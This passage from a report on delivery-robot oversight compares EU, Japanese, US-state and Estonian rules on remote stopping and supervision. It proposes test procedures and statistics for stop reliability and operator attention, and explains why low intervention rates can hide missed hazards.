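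The law's most useful provision for pedestrians requires the robot's control system to perform the safety functions on its own, even while carrying out a remote order, and requires a machine outside an enclosed zone to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles near it. This leaves sudden hazards to onboard protection, which is consistent with the stopping distances calculated earlier. The provisions on the supervisory function set no response time for the supervisor and no limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

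### Whether the AI Act's human-oversight article applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively. This includes being able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state.

Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply directly to a robot that counts as machinery. In July 2026 the European Union moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of product laws for which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 14 is not one of them. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body that works on occupational safety standards, describes the change as a late proposal that was contentious for a long time. The European Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to the text reprinted in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these requirements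 must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14.

Even then, they will cover only some robots. AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that an outside body must assess, or is itself such a product. The Machinery Regulation puts systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning in its strictest assessment category when they ensure a safety function. A robot may therefore qualify if its learned software recognises pedestrians and triggers the protective stop, but may not if a laser scanner with fixed rules triggers the stop and the learned software only plans the route. Manufacturers can also dispute whether a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory is "self-evolving".

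The AI Act separately requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Commission does not have to carry over that article, so the 2028 requirements will probably focus more on stop controls than on the people who operate them.

An earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to companies that use AI to score their operators' attention or performance, because the AI Act treats monitoring workers as a high-risk use.

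### Japan and two American states

Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has had a category for remotely operated small vehicles, which may travel at up to 6 km/h where pedestrians walk. The legal definition requires an emergency stop device. The company must notify the prefecture's public safety commission in advance. The remote operator must handle the controls reliably and move the robot at a speed and in a manner that does not endanger others. This is a duty of conduct, similar to a driver's duty of care, and the police or a court would judge after the event whether the operator met it.

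American law varies much more. By May 2023, 22 states had passed laws allowing delivery robots under certain conditions, according to *Navigating the Last Mile*, and cities add rules that sometimes contradict one another. Ohio's statute allows a delivery device on sidewalks only while an operator is actively controlling or monitoring it, whereas Virginia's 2017 law defines the device as one that can operate "with or without" a person's active control or monitoring. Both states require brakes that can bring the device to a controlled stop.

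Whether Ohio's rule is much stricter than Virginia's depends on what "monitoring" means. A person with 40 video feeds on a wall is arguably monitoring all 40 robots, even though most of them go unwatched at any given moment. Virginia's rule at least doesn't give the false impression that someone is watching every robot.

### Estonia's duties around an accident

Under Estonia's 2017 act, published in Riigi Teataja, a person who sets the robot's route or tells it to move or stop counts as its driver, to the extent that the robot acts on those commands. Remote assistance is therefore legally a form of driving. The company must not give control to anyone who is drunk or lacks the necessary skills, and it must keep unauthorised people from taking the robot over.

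Under the act, either the robot or its driver must assess the danger before a crossing and make sure that the robot can finish without stopping on the road. Because the software may do this alone, nobody at Starship had a legal duty to look at the light in Tallinn before the robot set off. While a robot is in use, the company must be reachable on the telephone number printed on it, or the authorities may have the robot towed away.

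After an accident, the driver or the company must make sure the robot stops and poses no further danger. If someone is hurt or killed and the driver can directly perceive this through a camera or similar device, the driver or company must notify the emergency centre and follow its instructions. The head of road safety at Estonia's Transport Administration described the same duties to ERR News after the October 2026 collision.

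The duty to call for help therefore depends on what the operator can see. In Tallinn, it may never have arisen, because the passengers fell inside the bus. The rule is fair to individual operators, who cannot report what they cannot see, but it requires less of a company with poor cameras than of one with good cameras. Requiring operators to ask the other party whether anyone is hurt would fix this.

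The act also requires the company to keep certain records for six months and produce them on demand. They include the robot's position and speed, its operating times to the second, every command with the identity of the person who gave it, the periods without human control, and sensor-detected faults that led someone to intervene. For the Tallinn collision, the six months end in late April 2027. Until then, the authorities can demand the log that shows how the robot got to the kerb afterwards.

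### What each law secures

The table adds the conditions for the Hamburg robot, which Thiel and colleagues operated under a special permit in Germany.

| Law or permit | Control | Watching | Acting in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Remote stop, start and move to safety, "where relevant" | Part of the time | Onboard protection must work by itself; no time limit for the supervisor |
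| Japan | Emergency stop device | Remote operator must handle the controls reliably | General duty not to endanger others |
| Ohio | Brakes | Someone must control or monitor | No response time |
| Virginia | Brakes | Not required | No response time |
| Estonia | Protection against unauthorised takeover | Not constant, but reachable by phone | Crossing must be safe to finish before it starts |
| Hamburg robot | Emergency stops on the robot and by radio; manual override at any time | Constant, by a person beside the robot | Brakes must achieve at least 3.5 m/s² |

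The Hamburg conditions come closest to ensuring that someone acts in time, because the person was a few steps away and could stop the robot without a mobile network. They also required one employee per robot, which no delivery company could afford. None of the other rules specifies how quickly a remote operator must respond, so a company can comply with all of them and still have operators who nearly always respond too late.

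### A test procedure

A company can measure what the laws do not specify. In the table, "proposal" marks a criterion that does not come from a law or standard. The proposed numbers suit the example robot and would need adjusting for a faster or heavier one.

| Test | Measure | Pass criterion | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Deceleration; behaviour on reset | At least 3.5 m/s²; robot stays stopped until someone resets it, and the reset does not start it | German road rules; ISO 13850 |
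| On-screen stop | Time from press to standstill at 6 km/h | At most 1.5 s, with no failures in 300 trials | Proposal |
| Cancel | Screen message compared with the robot's real state | Never "cancelled" before the task has ended; no movement without a new order | Proposal |
| Cut connection during remote driving | Time until braking starts | Automatic stop; at most 0.5 s after the last heartbeat | Stop from EU regulation; time is a proposal |
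| Frozen video | Time until the screen covers the picture; which commands still work | Starting is impossible; picture covered within 1 s; stop still works | Starting from EU regulation; the rest are proposals |
| Unannounced faults | Share of robots halted before a marked line | 29 out of 29 for each kind of hazard that operators are supposed to stop | Proposal |
| Peak-load drill | Waiting times; robots standing on roads | No robot enters a road without a free operator if it may need one; new orders stop when the average wait passes one minute | Proposal |
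| Log review after launch | Share of dangers found on video that operators acted on | No lower than in the unannounced tests | Proposal |

**Stops and cancellations.** Testers should try every device that can send a stop, including the screen of a colleague who does not hold the lock on the robot. They should repeat the test while the software is driving, while an operator is driving, during a pause and while the lid is moving. Testers can run the first trials with the wheels off the ground. Later trials need a fully loaded robot on a closed track with a slope and a wet surface, because grip and tipping cannot be tested on a bench.

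Thiel and colleagues note that a robot's safety systems have to be proven in all the conditions for which it is intended, so tests of the controls should match those conditions. They limited their own robot to daylight and light rain or snow, partly to keep testing manageable. A company that wants to deliver after dark, as Starship did in Tallinn, also has to test in the dark.

Testers should try degraded connections as well as pulling out a cable, which is the easy case. They should add two seconds of delay, drop a fifth of the messages, and block one direction at a time. If only the commands fail, the operator still sees perfect live video, but the robot doesn't respond to any button. Testers should also run separate trials that cut the connection just after someone presses stop, in the middle of a crossing, and during a cancellation, because these are the worst moments to lose it.

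To test for frozen video, the tester should freeze each camera separately while the others continue, because one still picture among three moving ones is easy to miss. The tester then sends a start command, which the robot should refuse, and a stop command, which it should obey. This is also a practical way to check whether the manufacturer has applied the literal reading of the EU regulation.

**Unannounced faults** test whether operators notice problems during ordinary work. For example, a robot on a closed path could approach grey sheeting that looks like wet concrete, with its software set to ignore the sheeting. The operator, who is also handling real calls, has to stop the robot before it reaches a marked line. A staff member hidden from the cameras stands by with a radio stop button.

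Operators should know that such tests take place but not when. The results should count towards assessing the system, not towards anyone's pay, or staff will start warning one another. The tests should also cover the end of a shift and the quiet hours, since attention declines during long watches. If a real robot needs urgent help, the hidden colleague ends the test.

Twenty-nine successes in a row would support a claim that operators stop at least 90% of hazards of that kind. Operators may well fail this test. If they do, the company cannot count on them for this hazard and has to add a sensor, lower the speed or change the route.

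A peak-load drill for the 60-robot example could have 30 simulated robots call within a minute, as they might in a power cut. The drill has to open real video streams, because many cameras at once may overload the office's connection. It should last at least half an hour, because a shorter drill might end before anyone had to decide whether to stop taking orders.

### How many stop trials are enough

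If a stop works in all of 300 independent trials, the true failure rate may still be above zero. The usual way to express the remaining doubt is a 95% upper limit, which is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20. For *n* trials without a failure, it is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

or roughly 3/*n*. With 300 trials the limit is about 1%.

An upper limit of 1% on the failure rate may not be low enough. If a fleet's operators press the on-screen stop 50 times a day, a 1% failure rate means one failed stop every two days. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. An automated rig that runs one trial every 30 seconds would need 25 hours, which is reasonable for a function this important.

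If one of the 300 trials fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The testers should find the cause, repair it and start again from zero. Running extra trials until the average looks acceptable would defeat the purpose of the test. This strict rule sometimes rejects a good system, because a stop that fails on average once in 1,000 presses has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 300.

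The most important condition is that the trials are independent. Three hundred presses on one robot in one afternoon mostly repeat the same trial, because the software, battery and mobile mast stay the same. It is better to spread the presses across robots, places, times of day and driving modes, though this leaves fewer trials for each condition. If the 300 trials cover five modes equally and a fault occurs only during remote driving, just 60 trials could reveal it. Sixty clean trials give an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate in that mode.

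Safety standards often require an emergency stop to have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Trials cannot establish this, because it would take three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a single robot. Engineers calculate the failure rate from the circuit's design and the known failure rates of its parts. The 300 trials are useful for finding mistakes in software and wiring, which the calculations can miss.

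### From hazard to halt

A reliable stop function prevents harm only if somebody uses it. Suppose that an operator notices 60% of hazards, judges 90% of those correctly and gets the command through in time in 80% of the remaining cases. The chain succeeds in

0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.432

or 43% of cases. Of 100 hazards, the operator misses 40 and misjudges six. In another 11 the operator makes the right decision but the robot stops too late.

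| Improvement | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Command always arrives in time | 54% |
| Judgement always correct | 48% |
| Operator notices 80% of hazards | 58% |

In this example, raising the share of hazards that operators notice from 60% to 80% would help more than even a perfect network. A company that knows only the overall 43% might spend its money on the wrong improvement, so the unannounced tests should record when the operator opened the right camera, what the first command was, and where the robot stopped.

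Each percentage must also be measured on the cases that got through the previous step. A bench test might show that 99% of stop commands arrive promptly. Multiplying by that figure would give a success rate of 53%, but that does not account for operators who noticed the hazard late and had no time left when they pressed the button. Testing the whole chain at once avoids this error. If 43 of 100 staged hazards were handled successfully, the true rate would probably lie between 34% and 53%.

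Onboard protection greatly increases the number of hazards that end safely. If sensors deal with 95 of 100 hazards and the operator stops 43% of the rest, about 97 end safely. But the operator will probably stop a smaller share of the hazards that sensors miss, because the robot gives no alert about them. If that share is only 10%, the total falls to 95.5, only 0.5 more than with the sensors alone.

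### What a low intervention rate means

Companies like to report how rarely a person has to intervene. That figure counts both necessary and unnecessary interventions, but leaves out situations that needed a person and that operators missed. For example, suppose two fleets each record ten necessary interventions a day and no unnecessary ones. They would report the same rate even if operators missed two of the 12 situations that needed a person in one fleet and 40 of the 50 in the other.

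A falling rate is just as ambiguous. The software may have improved, or operators may notice less because the company has given each of them more robots. Managers can also lower the rate by telling staff to leave the robots alone. Other records help to distinguish these explanations.

| Record | If the robots drive well | If operators watch poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Random video, reviewed by someone who has not seen the operators' log | Few dangers | Dangers on which nobody acted |
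| Protective stops and hard braking | Rare | Frequent, with no earlier action by an operator |
| Screen log of camera views | Right view opened soon after an alert | View opened late or never, or approval given almost at once |
| Requests for help | Few, with prompt answers | Many that expired without an answer |
| Damage reports, complaints and crew call-outs | Few | Events missing from the operators' log |
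| Unannounced tests | Operators catch most faults | Operators miss many |

The last row measures operator attention directly, regardless of software quality. A fleet with good robots and inattentive operators will look excellent until the robots encounter something new.

Reviewers can estimate the total number of dangers from a random sample of video. Suppose operators acted on 40 dangers in a month, and reviewers find 20 in a random sample of that month's video. If operators had acted on eight of those 20, they caught about 40%, which suggests roughly 100 dangers in the month. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. The estimated total is also likely to be too low, because reviewers cannot find dangers that no camera recorded.

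The records authorities have asked for would not be enough for this comparison. Estonia's act covers records of commands and of the faults that led to an intervention, and the Hamburg robot stored distances, takeovers and returns to automated driving at the suggestion of its testing organisation. An inspector could calculate an intervention rate from either set, but to find the dangers that nobody acted on, the inspector would also need the random video, the unanswered requests and a log of what each operator had on screen.
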